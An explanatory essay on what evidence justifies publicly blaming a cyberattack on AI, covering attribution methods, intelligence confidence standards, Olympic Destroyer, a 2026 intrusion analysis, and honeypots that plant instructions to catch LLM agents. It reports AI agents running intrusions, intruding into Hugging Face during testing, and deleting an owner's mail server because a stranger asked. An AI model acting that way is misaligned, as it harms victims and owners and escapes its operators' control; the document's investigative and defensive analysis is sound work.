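# Standards of Evidence for Publicly Blaming an Incident on AI

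## What is being claimed when an incident is blamed on AI?

Attribution is a reasoned conclusion about who or what was behind an incident. The term is most common in cybersecurity, where investigators work back from abnormal activity on a computer towards a machine, a person or a government. A public attribution is one that a government or company announces. The standard of evidence is how strong the evidence must be before anyone makes a given claim.

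For most of the field's history, the candidates for blame were people and the states or gangs behind them. AI agents have complicated this. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that by the end of November 2026 CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" intrusions involving attack software built on such agents.

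Official statements about these incidents differ considerably in what they claim. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a cyberattack on the department that pays the country's pensions and benefits. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that he first said the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" AI involvement. He then went further in that answer, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office kept to the weaker wording that day. Nobody in government named a suspect or the agency that had made the assessment, and Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or had carried out the attack itself. In *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), ABC News reports that Canada, announcing an incident of its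 own, spoke of activity "apparently involving" AI tools.

Many listeners will take all of this to mean "AI did it". That sentence runs together five claims:

1. Involvement: an AI system played some part in the incident.
2. Autonomy: the system acted without a person directing or approving each step.
3. Identity: it was a particular model, run by a particular party.
4. Responsibility: a person or organisation must answer for it, through intent or negligence.
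5. Causation: what the system did caused the harm.

Cybersecurity researchers have long distinguished between kinds of attribution. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) imagines an attack on a US military computer that comes from a hijacked machine in Arkansas. The man who typed the commands is in Greece and belongs to a Russian crime group, whose leader is a friend of an officer in Russia's security service. Lin argues that the attack can be attributed to the machine, the perpetrator at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible, and that the right answer depends on what the person asking wants to do. A technician who needs to block traffic only needs to identify the machine. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) instead distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution, each with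 its own evidence. For AI-initiated operations by states, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and holds that a finding on one does not entail a finding on another.

An agent is a new kind of intermediary between George and the machine in Arkansas. Unlike a hijacked computer, it makes choices, but no court can question it about why it made them, so autonomy needs to be claimed separately.

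### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy here means the degree to which an AI agent acts without a person directing or approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A simple agent that runs calculations unattended all day has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before every action. The sophistication of an attack is therefore poor evidence that nobody was directing it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists other scales, including some that grade autonomy by the agent's own role or by how well it performs. Two experts using different scales could agree on all the facts of an incident and still report different levels of autonomy.

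At the low end of AI involvement, a person asks a chatbot for code and runs it. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes this as a human act to which AI has contributed only content. At a slightly higher level, an agent proposes break-in steps that the person would not have thought of, and the person decides whether to take each one.

Another kind of claim is that an AI agent was given a target and then worked alone. The attack platforms Artex and Cairn, for example, turn a goal described in words into commands and, as Greig noted, need little human interaction after that. In November 2026, Google's security researchers announced what they believe is the first attack that AI ran from end to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares widely used software before and after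 each security fix, infers the flaw, writes code to exploit it and launches that code. Google found no human in the loop at any stage of the operation, but that finding doesn't establish who started it. Somebody had set the system up, since its configuration file included instructions for its user on where to enter the keys that give access to commercial models.

At the far end, an agent pursues a goal nobody intended. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that is told to reduce cancellations, finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. The best-known real case is the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Even there, people had chosen the goal, the tools and the permissions, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.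 Agents in both these cases and Google's may run for days without supervision. The main difference is that here the agent is not doing what its operator wanted.

### A hospital network, encrypted overnight

Suppose something starts encrypting files on a hospital's network at 1:10 on a Sunday morning and has encrypted nearly all of them by 4:00. Nobody demands a ransom. The hospital's IT contractor runs an AI agent that manages the backups. At 9:00, a spokeswoman tells reporters that AI attacked the hospital.

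Her claim that AI was involved would be well supported if investigators had recovered agent software from a machine the intruder used, or if an AI company had found the attack's commands in its own records. She is more likely to cite the attack's speed. CISA's view is that AI tools let hackers work faster and against more targets without changing their tactics, but ordinary programs are fast too. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program with no AI in it, infected thousands of computers within a day. Her claim would be weaker if investigators recovered the complete set of attack tools and found a fixed script that ran the same steps in the same order at every victim. Even that would only rule out the use of AI on the night of the attack, because the script's author could have written it with a chatbot months before and left no sign of this at the hospital. Involvement of that kind is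 almost impossible to rule out, so a public claim of it should carry little weight.

If the investigators do find an agent, whether it acted autonomously depends on what passed between it and its operator. The claim would be supported by a session record that shows one instruction at midnight, then three hours in which the agent tried things, failed and changed course without a human message. Evidence that a person approved each step beforehand would refute it. The hospital's own logs can't be used to tell these cases apart, because a command looks the same on arrival whether or not someone approved it.

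"Which system was it?" can be a question about the attack software, the model behind it or the party running both. After an attack in October 2026, a European Commission spokesman described an "AI-generated cyber campaign" (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*) and said it "was done with AI tools" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*). The first phrase suggests that a machine ran the campaign, while the second would cover a person using a chatbot. The EU's cybersecurity body had reportedly identified the tool as Artex, but that identified neither the model nor the attacker, because Artex is free for anyone to download, calls commercial models from other companies and, according to the FBI, is used by both criminals and state-sponsored groups.

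For the hospital, the best evidence for a claim of identity would be developer logs, an AI company's records of what its models were asked and what they did. Requests under one account that matched the commands run on the hospital's systems in content and timing would be hard to explain otherwise. If the named company searched complete logs for the right hours and found no match, the claim would fail. A model's name in a recovered file is much weaker evidence, because an intruder can plant any name there as a false flag, to make the incident look like someone else's work.

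A claim about who is responsible needs evidence about people. An instruction to encrypt the hospital's files would show intent, but the contractor's agent may have encrypted them without one while trying to "secure" the backups. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, distinguishes a user who directs a hack, a user whose vague instructions lead to one, and an agent that does what neither its developer nor its operator foresaw. In the last case, according to the advisory, criminal intent is much harder to prove unless the operator had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions. An investigator would look for these in the contractor's files. Tight permissions, working alarms and no earlier trouble would count against negligence, and proof that someone had stolen the contractor's account would point to the thief instead.

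Clearing the contractor might also shift attention to the agent's maker. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that a developer may bear primary liability if its system allowed harmful actions without any human review. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because a stranger asked it to. It is clear which agent acted, but the stranger, the owner and the developers who gave the agent unrestricted control of the computer could all still be to blame.

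Causation is the claim people most readily take for granted. Records showing that the encrypting program started under the agent's control, and that files changed only afterwards, would support it. The claim would be false if the encryption began before the agent arrived, or if a second intruder's program encrypted the files. A second intruder is plausible, since Google's researchers found a script designed to erase rival attackers' hidden access points.

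Anyone blaming an AI also needs to rule out an accident. Lin warns that a bad result may come from a bad input. If a technician told the backup agent to encrypt everything, the agent did as instructed. Some of the harm may also come from people's response to the incident. Officials took Britain's welfare services offline in November as a precaution, and the Commission took several of its services offline too. If hospital staff shut down the laboratory system by hand at two in the morning, Monday's cancelled tests result from that decision as well as from the attack. An honest account would mention the decision, even if it was the right one.

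Investigators can also prove one of these claims without settling the others. They might prove that an agent encrypted the files without ever learning which model it ran on, and police might arrest the person who launched the agent before anyone knows how closely that person was watching it.

### Who makes the claim, and what they can see

Different organisations hold the evidence for the five claims. The victim has records from its own machines, which show the commands, network traffic, source addresses and damage. These records are the best evidence of causation but poor evidence of identity because, as Chocron and colleagues explain, they don't identify the AI company, session or account behind the agent. The AI developer can see requests to its model and the accounts that sent them, but not the agent's other tools or what happened in the outside world. Neither can match the attack to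 an account without the other's records. If the attacker runs a model on its own hardware, no developer has logs of its use.

Security firms see many victims, and sometimes the attackers' own equipment. Google's researchers examined a staging server, where intruders keep their tools and stolen data, and found evidence of French targets in media, entertainment and education. They called the hackers Russian-speaking because the code contained comments in Russian, but they did not name a group or a state.

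Police can legally compel access to evidence. In Lin's scenario, they use a subpoena to learn which subscriber held an internet address and a warrant to search her computer. However, the provider may no longer have the record, and if the computer is abroad, police need help from foreign authorities. Intelligence agencies can draw on hacker forums they have infiltrated or on sensors they placed in an adversary's networks beforehand. Such sensors reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea.

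Ministers usually see none of this first-hand. They get a summary, which should state both likelihood (how probable the analysts think the conclusion is) and confidence (how good they think the evidence and reasoning behind it are). They can easily leave out either one in a spoken answer. Ministers also have purposes of their own. Rid and Buchanan write in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that "attribution is what states make of it", and *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) lists several goals of naming an attacker, including setting norms, deterring the next attack, forcing the adversary to rebuild its tools and getting defenders to fix their systems.

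Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods are good enough for a single incident, once investigators combine platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal powers. This takes time, which the hospital's spokeswoman did not have when she spoke at nine in the morning.

### Two ways to be wrong

She could be wrong to blame AI. Shortly before the November attack, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said that AI-assisted intrusions were rising but exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that organisations needed to get basic security right. If the hospital's real problem was a stolen password and an unpatched server, blaming AI makes an ordinary failure sound unavoidable. The hospital may spend its money on the wrong defences, and an AI company may face an accusation it cannot easily disprove.

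The opposite error is to miss AI's part. Investigators then record an agent's work as routine ransomware, the developer never learns that it should close an account, and other hospitals get no warning. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had used novel AI capabilities or conventional methods. Without one, officials cannot count such cases or prepare for more of them. In the hospital's case, detectives might spend months hunting for criminals who do not exist while the contractor's agent keeps managing backups at other hospitals.

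A stricter standard of evidence makes wrongful blame rarer and missed cases more common. The right balance depends on which claim is being made and what will follow from it. A quiet warning to other hospitals to check for a particular piece of software does little harm if it proves mistaken, so it can reasonably go out on Sunday afternoon, but it would not be reasonable to name the contractor or a foreign government that early.

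## How do cyber investigators and intelligence analysts decide what they can say?

Investigators had a method for attributing cyberattacks long before AI agents existed. The best-known description of it is a 2015 article by Rid and Buchanan, who drew on interviews and group discussions with analysts at security firms and in government. They sort the work into three levels: technical (how the intrusion worked), operational (what kind of campaign it was and what the attackers were capable of), and strategic (who was responsible and why). Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic, because files and logs can show how someone broke in but rarely show the motive.

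Technical work usually starts from indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion that others can look for in their own systems. Some are single items, such as an internet address or a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that stays the same unless the file changes. Others are patterns, such as deceptive emails to junior staff followed by remote logins from their computers to other machines. Investigators also use these traces to try to work out what the intruder wanted. The code of one espionage operation, Ouroboros, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which a credit-card thief would have little reason to look for.

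Operational analysts combine such findings with what they know about the target and its enemies to form competing hypotheses. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, required details of the plant that were very hard to get, and its developers needed centrifuges of the same type to test it on. Rid and Buchanan conclude that few governments, and probably no one else, could have done this.

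Strategic conclusions usually need evidence from outside the victim's network. In 1998, American officials discovered that foreign spies had been copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. Investigators could attribute it to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they had added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings to the digital evidence. They checked the images for newly installed communications equipment.

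Investigators can sometimes trace an intrusion to an organisation because one person was careless. In 2014, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike followed the online name "cpyy" from a series of intrusions to a man called Chen Ping, and then to a photo album. Military hats and buildings in the pictures led him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this attribution convincing because several kinds of evidence support it, though they note that two other leading firms were more sceptical of research into individuals.

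They also treat communication as part of attribution, because outsiders see little of the rest of the process. In October 2012, the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and then, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. Journalists reported this as an accusation, although he had offered no evidence connecting the two. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, the indictment listed the victims, the stolen data and the dates, but even it contained less forensic detail than the security firm Mandiant's report on the officers' unit, published 15 months earlier.

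Rid and Buchanan argue for publishing more, because it makes the accusation more credible, lets other experts improve on it and helps defenders check their own networks. But publishing more also warns the attackers. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language espionage campaign, shut it down within an hour of the security firm Kaspersky's report on it.

### Indicators, and groups without names

The US Director of National Intelligence's *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018) lists five kinds of indicator: tradecraft (an attacker's habitual ways of working), infrastructure (the attacker's servers and addresses), malware, intent, and information from outside sources such as security firms. It ranks tradecraft highest because people change their tools more easily than their habits. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* groups similar indicators differently and lists the choice of victim separately.

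These indicators vary greatly in strength. Researchers were reasonably sure that Stuxnet and a spying program called Duqu were written by the same people, because the two shared important modules that were not in general circulation. Widely available code is much weaker evidence. The Chinese officers' servers checked for instructions only during Shanghai business hours and paused at lunchtime, which is suggestive, but anyone could program that schedule. Language is also easy to fake. According to PortSwigger's *Hacking groups are keen to “blend in with the noise”*, state hackers have moved towards publicly available tools, which has made private firms less confident about blaming China in particular. Ransomware gangs also imitate state hackers by borrowing techniques from published research on them, as Jon DiMaggio explains in TechTarget's *Why it's difficult to attribute nation-state attacks*.

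Security firms often group activity before they name who is behind it. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes how analysts use shared domain registrations, security certificates and hosting providers to link attacks into a cluster, a set of intrusions that probably have the same operator. Under Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework*, analysts score the strength of each piece of evidence, test the grouping against other explanations and assign a final name only when the data support one. Mandiant gives each unidentified cluster a number. In December 2020 it tracked the intruders who had tampered with SolarWinds software as UNC2452, and it merged them into a known Russian group only in April 2022. In the meantime, its customers could use the cluster's indicators to search their own networks.

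A cluster is itself a judgement, and two firms may draw its boundaries differently. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019) points out that a firm's picture of an attacker depends on what the firm can see, its position and its incentives, and that customers eager to accuse someone add to the pressure to name an attacker.

### The rules that followed Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. American forces invaded the following year, but the search for the weapons failed. A research paper from the US National Intelligence University notes that the estimate gave levels of confidence without explaining what they meant. In 2004, the intelligence failure over Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require that someone check whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community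 Directive 203 followed in 2007. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

The directive tells analysts to identify their sources and describe how good they are, including any motive to mislead. Analysts must separate information from assumptions and judgements, and explain how the conclusion would change if an important assumption proved wrong. They must also assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, list what new evidence would change their minds. An analyst writing about the hospital encryption case would have to disclose that some of the logs came from the IT contractor, which has an obvious interest in the answer. If the timeline depended on the backup server's clock being right, the analyst would have to disclose that too.

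ODNI says analysts should not avoid a difficult judgement merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, but they must express likelihood in standard terms with fixed percentages. British analysts use a similar scale, called the probability yardstick.

| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
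| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges, which should discourage arguments about whether a judgement deserves 79% or 81%. It also has no term for an even chance. Its difference from the American scale matters most just below the middle, where an American analyst who puts the chance of AI involvement at 40% must call it "unlikely", while a British colleague would call the same chance a "realistic possibility". Many newspaper readers would take these for opposite findings.

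Politicians giving speeches don't have to follow these standards. Burnham's phrase "we are confirming" appears on neither scale. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* compared several governments' statements and found that only some mentioned evidence or how probable the conclusion was.

### Three suspects at the hospital

Directive 203 requires analysts to consider alternatives but lets them choose the technique. A common choice is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the rival explanations and looks for evidence that conflicts with each one. Qintel's *From Chatter to Chain of Custody* recommends this method for cyberattacks and includes a copycat and a false flag among the rivals. It advises scoring only inconsistencies, because most evidence fits the favourite explanation and its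 rivals equally well.

Suppose investigators at the hospital are considering whether a person typing commands, a fixed script or an AI agent caused the incident. They have found four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Person | Script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack began at 1:10 on a Sunday morning | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Commands arrived every few seconds for nearly three hours, with no pause longer than a minute | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
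| After a failed login, the next commands responded to that machine's error message | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| The recovered code contains comments in Russian | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The hour and the Russian comments fit every suspect, so they don't help to choose between them. The speed counts against a person and the response to the error counts against a script, so only the agent fits all the evidence. Announcing that AI did it would still be premature at this point.

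But the list left out a fourth suspect who also fits all the evidence: a person who ran a script and stepped in whenever it failed. To choose between the agent and the person with a script, investigators need to estimate how well each explains the evidence. Suppose they think a record like this one is six times as probable if the attacker was an agent, because a person would probably have paused for more than a minute at some point. They also need a base rate, meaning how common each kind of attack is in general. If people with scripts carry out three such attacks for every one by an agent, the odds are 6 to 3 in favour of the agent, a 67% probability. If the ratio is nine to one, the odds are 6 to 9, and the probability falls to 40%.

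On the first assumption, analysts would call an agent "likely". On the second, working from the same logs, US analysts would call it "unlikely" and UK analysts would call it a "realistic possibility".

### Likely, with low confidence

Analysts deal with this by reporting their confidence in the evidence and reasoning separately from the likelihood. If the hospital's investigators think three to one is the better guess, they might write:

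> An AI agent likely chose the commands in this attack. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we have seen only the hospital's logs and do not know how common such attacks are.

"Likely" expresses the 67% probability, while "low confidence" means that the number could change a lot if someone finds a better base rate or another set of logs. The same 67% could be a high-confidence judgement if investigators had fully solved 300 very similar attacks and found an agent behind 200 of them, because one more case would hardly change the figure. The level of confidence shouldn't affect a bet that has to be placed tonight, but it should matter a great deal to an official deciding whether to accuse a company tonight or wait a week, because in the low-confidence case waiting may well change the answer.

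ODNI's directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers confuse them. The idea of rating the two separately is older than the directive. *IC's Struggle to Express* says the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages for likelihood in two of its main report series in January 1976. According to the National Intelligence University, the agency also used letters to show its confidence in the sources, and later dropped the scheme.

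The university's paper criticizes how the distinction works in practice. The 2007 directive did not define confidence levels, so agencies made up their own criteria. All gave the most weight to the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most reports seem to settle on "moderate" confidence. The two ratings are also not fully independent. The paper calls it nonsensical to write with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, because such thin evidence cannot justify a probability above 95%.

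The 2018 attribution guide did define the confidence levels for cyber cases. High confidence means that the evidence is beyond a reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing, and the alternatives have only circumstantial support. Low confidence means that more than half the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps. These definitions are easier to apply, but they mix confidence with likelihood again, because a conclusion beyond reasonable doubt is also very probable. When a government says it has "high confidence" in a cyber attribution, listeners can't tell which meaning it intends unless it also gives the likelihood.

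### Olympic Destroyer

The best-known test of these methods came on 9 February 2018, when malware struck the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the opening ceremony. It disrupted the wireless network and the website where spectators printed tickets. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer and within days had published clues pointing to three different countries.

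The clues pointing to North Korea looked most convincing. Part of the code that Olympic Destroyer used to erase files resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) describes how analysts had already used matches in malware, domain names and addresses to tie Lazarus to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Kaspersky's researchers then found stronger evidence, an exact match between the "Rich header" in Olympic Destroyer and one in Lazarus malware. A Rich header is a hidden block of data, common in Windows programs, that records which tools the programmer used to build them. Other firms noticed fragments similar to code from Chinese groups, and a method of stealing passwords that resembled earlier attacks linked to Russia.

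A conflict with the rest of the file exposed the header as a fake. The header indicated a Microsoft programming tool from the late 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that tool came out. Kaspersky had found a false flag, a header that someone had copied from a Lazarus program and pasted in. The discovery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not show who was responsible.

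That answer came mostly from infrastructure. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security firm FireEye, started with one of the attackers' malicious documents and followed its server connections to other documents and addresses. One trail led to a domain that hackers had used in 2016 against American election systems, an operation US prosecutors had blamed on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In October 2020, the United States charged six GRU officers over Olympic Destroyer and several other attacks. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* also lists reused infrastructure among the mistakes that exposed the attackers in that case.

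American intelligence officials had reached a conclusion much sooner. About two weeks after the ceremony, The Washington Post reported that they believed the GRU had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean. This supports the argument in The Cipher Brief's *False Flags in Cyberspace* that such tricks may be meant to make the public doubt any accusation and so weaken the political will to respond. They are not necessarily meant to fool intelligence services, which have other sources.

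The case also complicates some standard advice from Qintel, which tells analysts to give unusual traces of programming tools more weight than language or timestamps. The Rich header was such a trace, and it was rare, but anyone with a Lazarus sample could easily copy it. Analysts need to ask both how many suspects a clue fits and how hard it would have been to fake. Reused servers are better evidence in the second respect, because an attacker usually can't plant a connection to servers that somebody else controlled two years earlier.

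### What carries over to AI agents

Much of this practice works unchanged when one of the suspects is an AI agent. Investigators can still separate how, what and who, disclose where their logs came from, and publish a cluster of activity without naming who was behind it. Infrastructure also keeps much of its value as evidence, because somebody has to rent the servers and pay for access to a model, and that person can make the same mistakes as the GRU's officers. But this evidence identifies the operator and reveals little about whether the operator was directing the attack or had left the agent running unattended.

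When attackers use AI, the indicators that depend on human habits lose the most reliability, including the tradecraft that the 2018 guide ranks highest. Analysts can infer a time zone from when an attacker works and takes breaks, but an agent doesn't need breaks, and its hours of activity may reflect when someone launched it, or only when the target was reachable. A model can write comments in fluent Russian for an operator who knows none, even when nobody intends to deceive. Analysts also link malware to a particular group by comparing how programmers name variables and phrase messages. If a model wrote the code, the style may be the model's and appear in code from thousands of unconnected customers.

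Grouping attacks by the tools used can now mislead investigators in two ways. An agent that writes new code for every victim can make one campaign look like several unrelated ones. And when many operators use the same free platform, such as Artex, a firm that clusters by tools would attribute all their attacks to a single attacker.

An attack's sophistication is also a weaker clue to who was behind it, because an AI agent can supply knowledge its operator lacks. Investigators of Stuxnet could exclude almost everyone because so few organisations had the knowledge to build it. Physical requirements still narrow the list of suspects, since a language model can't provide centrifuges to practise on.

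The strategic question of who did it and why raises a different problem, because it assumes that somebody wanted the result. Rid and Buchanan allow for accidents, such as an intruder who breaks something while looking around, but that person still meant to intrude. If the contractor's agent encrypted the hospital's files while trying to protect them, no one had a motive that fits the damage. Analysts who expect a motive may assume one without evidence. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without sufficient evidence, that Iran gave the orders. If a ransomware gang were in the news that week, the hospital would be similarly tempted to blame it.

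## What traces show that an AI agent carried out an attack?

Without logs from the model's developer, a victim has only the records from its own machines. Malware that calls a language model from the infected computer leaves those calls in the network traffic. But an agent running on the attacker's own equipment leaves only its commands, which may not be enough to show that a model chose them.

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) argues that the traces of an attack can show that an AI agent carried it out. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud-security firm that recorded an intrusion on 10 May 2026. The attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code in a web browser, and copied two cloud credentials from the machine running it. About an hour later, the attacker used the credentials to fetch a login key from Amazon's storage service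 for passwords and keys, sending 12 requests from 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds. The attacker then used the key to log in to a gateway server, and found and copied an internal database in eight short sessions that took 113 seconds in total.

Clark asks whether someone wrote the commands before the session or an AI composed them during it. He doesn't rely on the speed or the changing addresses, since sophisticated scripts have both, but he finds four other signs in those 113 seconds that an AI composed the commands. Each sign has to be tested against three other explanations: a skilled person at the keyboard, a good script, or a person pasting in commands from a chatbot, which is often the hardest to exclude.

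### Four signs in 113 seconds

Clark's main sign of an AI agent is that the attacker seemed to improvise. The attacker asked the database for a list of its tables and, eight seconds later, for everything in a table called "credential". After another 22 seconds, the attacker used a single command to copy six tables with names such as "api_key", "flow" and "message". Nothing on the gateway server revealed which application the database belonged to. The names resemble those used by Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but no release of Langflow has a "credential" table. Clark concludes that the attacker was guessing from general knowledge, as a language model does, because nobody would script such an odd list in advance.

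This is good evidence against a fixed script. It is evidence against a person only if the attacker was guessing, and the attacker had just asked the database for the list. If the database returned the six names, anyone reading them would have known what to copy. Clark doesn't print the database's reply, which would settle whether the attacker was guessing. The request, as he prints it, has misplaced quotation marks that would have produced an error message instead of a list. If the attacker sent it in that form, the guess was real, but the error may have been introduced in publication.

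Clark also found a note in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", at the start of a block of commands that searched for passwords. Computers skip such comments, so it had no effect on the attack, and Clark interprets it as a model's planning that ended up in its commands. But programmers also write notes to themselves, and a script includes its author's comments every time it runs. Clark accepts that a person could have left the note, but not while sending commands from six addresses at a "sub-second" pace. The addresses are weak evidence of an AI agent, because the relay service the attacker used changes them automatically, whether a person or a model is sending the commands. Clark's own timestamps also show a much slower pace than he claims.

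Many of the commands also seemed designed to produce output for a machine to read. They printed a line of dashes between results, cut long output to 30 or 40 lines, and turned off the page-by-page display meant for people. One ran six database queries. These choices help an agent, which has to separate the results and can fit only limited text in the model's working memory. Clark adds that every command discarded its error messages, but two of the database commands he quotes keep them.

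He concedes that any one of these five habits can appear in a well-made human script, but argues that all five together point to AI. How strongly they do so depends on whether the habits are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each is three times as common among agents as among other attackers. If the habits are independent, all five together favour an agent by 243 to 1. But a person who sends each block of commands through a separate short connection, and gets the results back as one lump of text, has reason to adopt most of these habits at once. If all five follow from that one choice, they favour an agent by only about 3 to 1.

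The last sign is that the attacker kept reusing earlier output. It found a password in a file and used it in a database command 13 seconds later, and it picked the login key from a list it had received about 20 seconds before. Any competent intruder uses what they find, and Clark grants that a script could do the same with enough programming. But he finds it telling that the attacker reused whatever was easy to copy and guessed the rest. This argument therefore depends on the database guess and is only as strong as that evidence.

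The evidence makes it unlikely that a fixed script carried out the attack. It is less able to rule out a skilled person using prepared commands, and least able to rule out someone pasting in a chatbot's suggestions. In that last case a model wrote the commands, so it would be accurate to say that AI was involved but not that it acted autonomously.

### The report's timings

Several of Clark's statements about time disagree with the times he recorded.

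| | In the text | In the recorded times |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole attack | Under one hour | About 69 minutes |
| Delay between collecting the cloud credentials and first using them | Four minutes | 62 minutes from the start of collection, 48 from the end of that session |
| Pace of commands on the gateway server | "Sub-second", but also one block every 10 seconds | 8 to 22 seconds between the blocks he prints |

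The Hacker News, a trade publication, gave the total as "a little over an hour". The four minutes may be a slip, since almost exactly four minutes separate the first request to Amazon from the first login to the gateway server. The pace matters much more than the total because Clark uses it to rule out a person. A person couldn't type a ten-line block of commands in 13 seconds but could easily paste one.

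The 48-minute silence bears on whether the attack was autonomous. Clark attributes it to the attacker moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another, which sounds like something a person might do. His colleague Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, writes that human decisions leave noticeable breaks in an attack's timeline, whereas an AI attacker "doesn't pause". She then describes the May intrusion as having had no hesitation between steps, although by her own test the silence is evidence of a human.

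It isn't conclusive evidence, because software can also wait. But the signs of an agent all come from the final two minutes, and they can't show who decided to target the gateway server. Clark claims that an agent took over after the break-in. Morin claims that the whole operation ran "without a human leading the way", which the recorded times don't support.

Sysdig sells software that detects intrusions as they happen. Clark recommends this kind of tool, and the page advertises one of the company's products. That is a reason to check his reasoning. Readers can do so because he printed the commands and the times, whereas the British government provided nothing comparable in November.

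Morin describes stronger evidence from a later ransomware case, which Sysdig calls JadePuffer. A login attempt failed, and 31 seconds later the attacker sent 15 lines of code that corrected the cause. A prewritten script would not have contained the correction, and an unaided person could not have diagnosed the fault and typed the code in that time. A person working with a chatbot might just have managed it.

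Even when investigators know that an attacker has an AI agent, a person using scripts is still a realistic explanation for the attack. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up an agent running on the model DeepSeek. Given a task, the agent looked for promising flaws, downloaded attack code and chose targets, but it failed to break into any of them. Working by hand with conventional tools, the hacker ran commands on 11 marimo installations through the same flaw as in Clark's case.

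Unit 42 could tell the two campaigns apart because the agent had accidentally published its operator's home directory online, including the agent's session logs. Investigators who had only the victims' logs and a tip about the hacker's AI tools might easily have blamed the agent for the 11 successful break-ins.

### Decoys that test the attacker

Defenders can prepare a test in advance instead of interpreting commands afterwards. A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks worth attacking and records what intruders do. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe one they built for AI agents in 2024. They hid instructions where an intruder's software would receive them, such as in the login greeting. One message offered a secret command that needed the name of the first US president. A language model can read such an offer and supply the name, which an ordinary attack script cannot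 do.

People can do this too, so Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the message and type. Most of the ordinary bots attacking the decoy were just as fast. A quick reply therefore ruled out a person but not an ordinary bot, so to identify an agent, the researchers needed a quick reply that also showed understanding.

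In about three months, their decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted interactions and eight possible AI agents. In one session, the attacker followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers suspected that a human was playing along. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that by early 2026 the totals had reached more than 21 million attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests.

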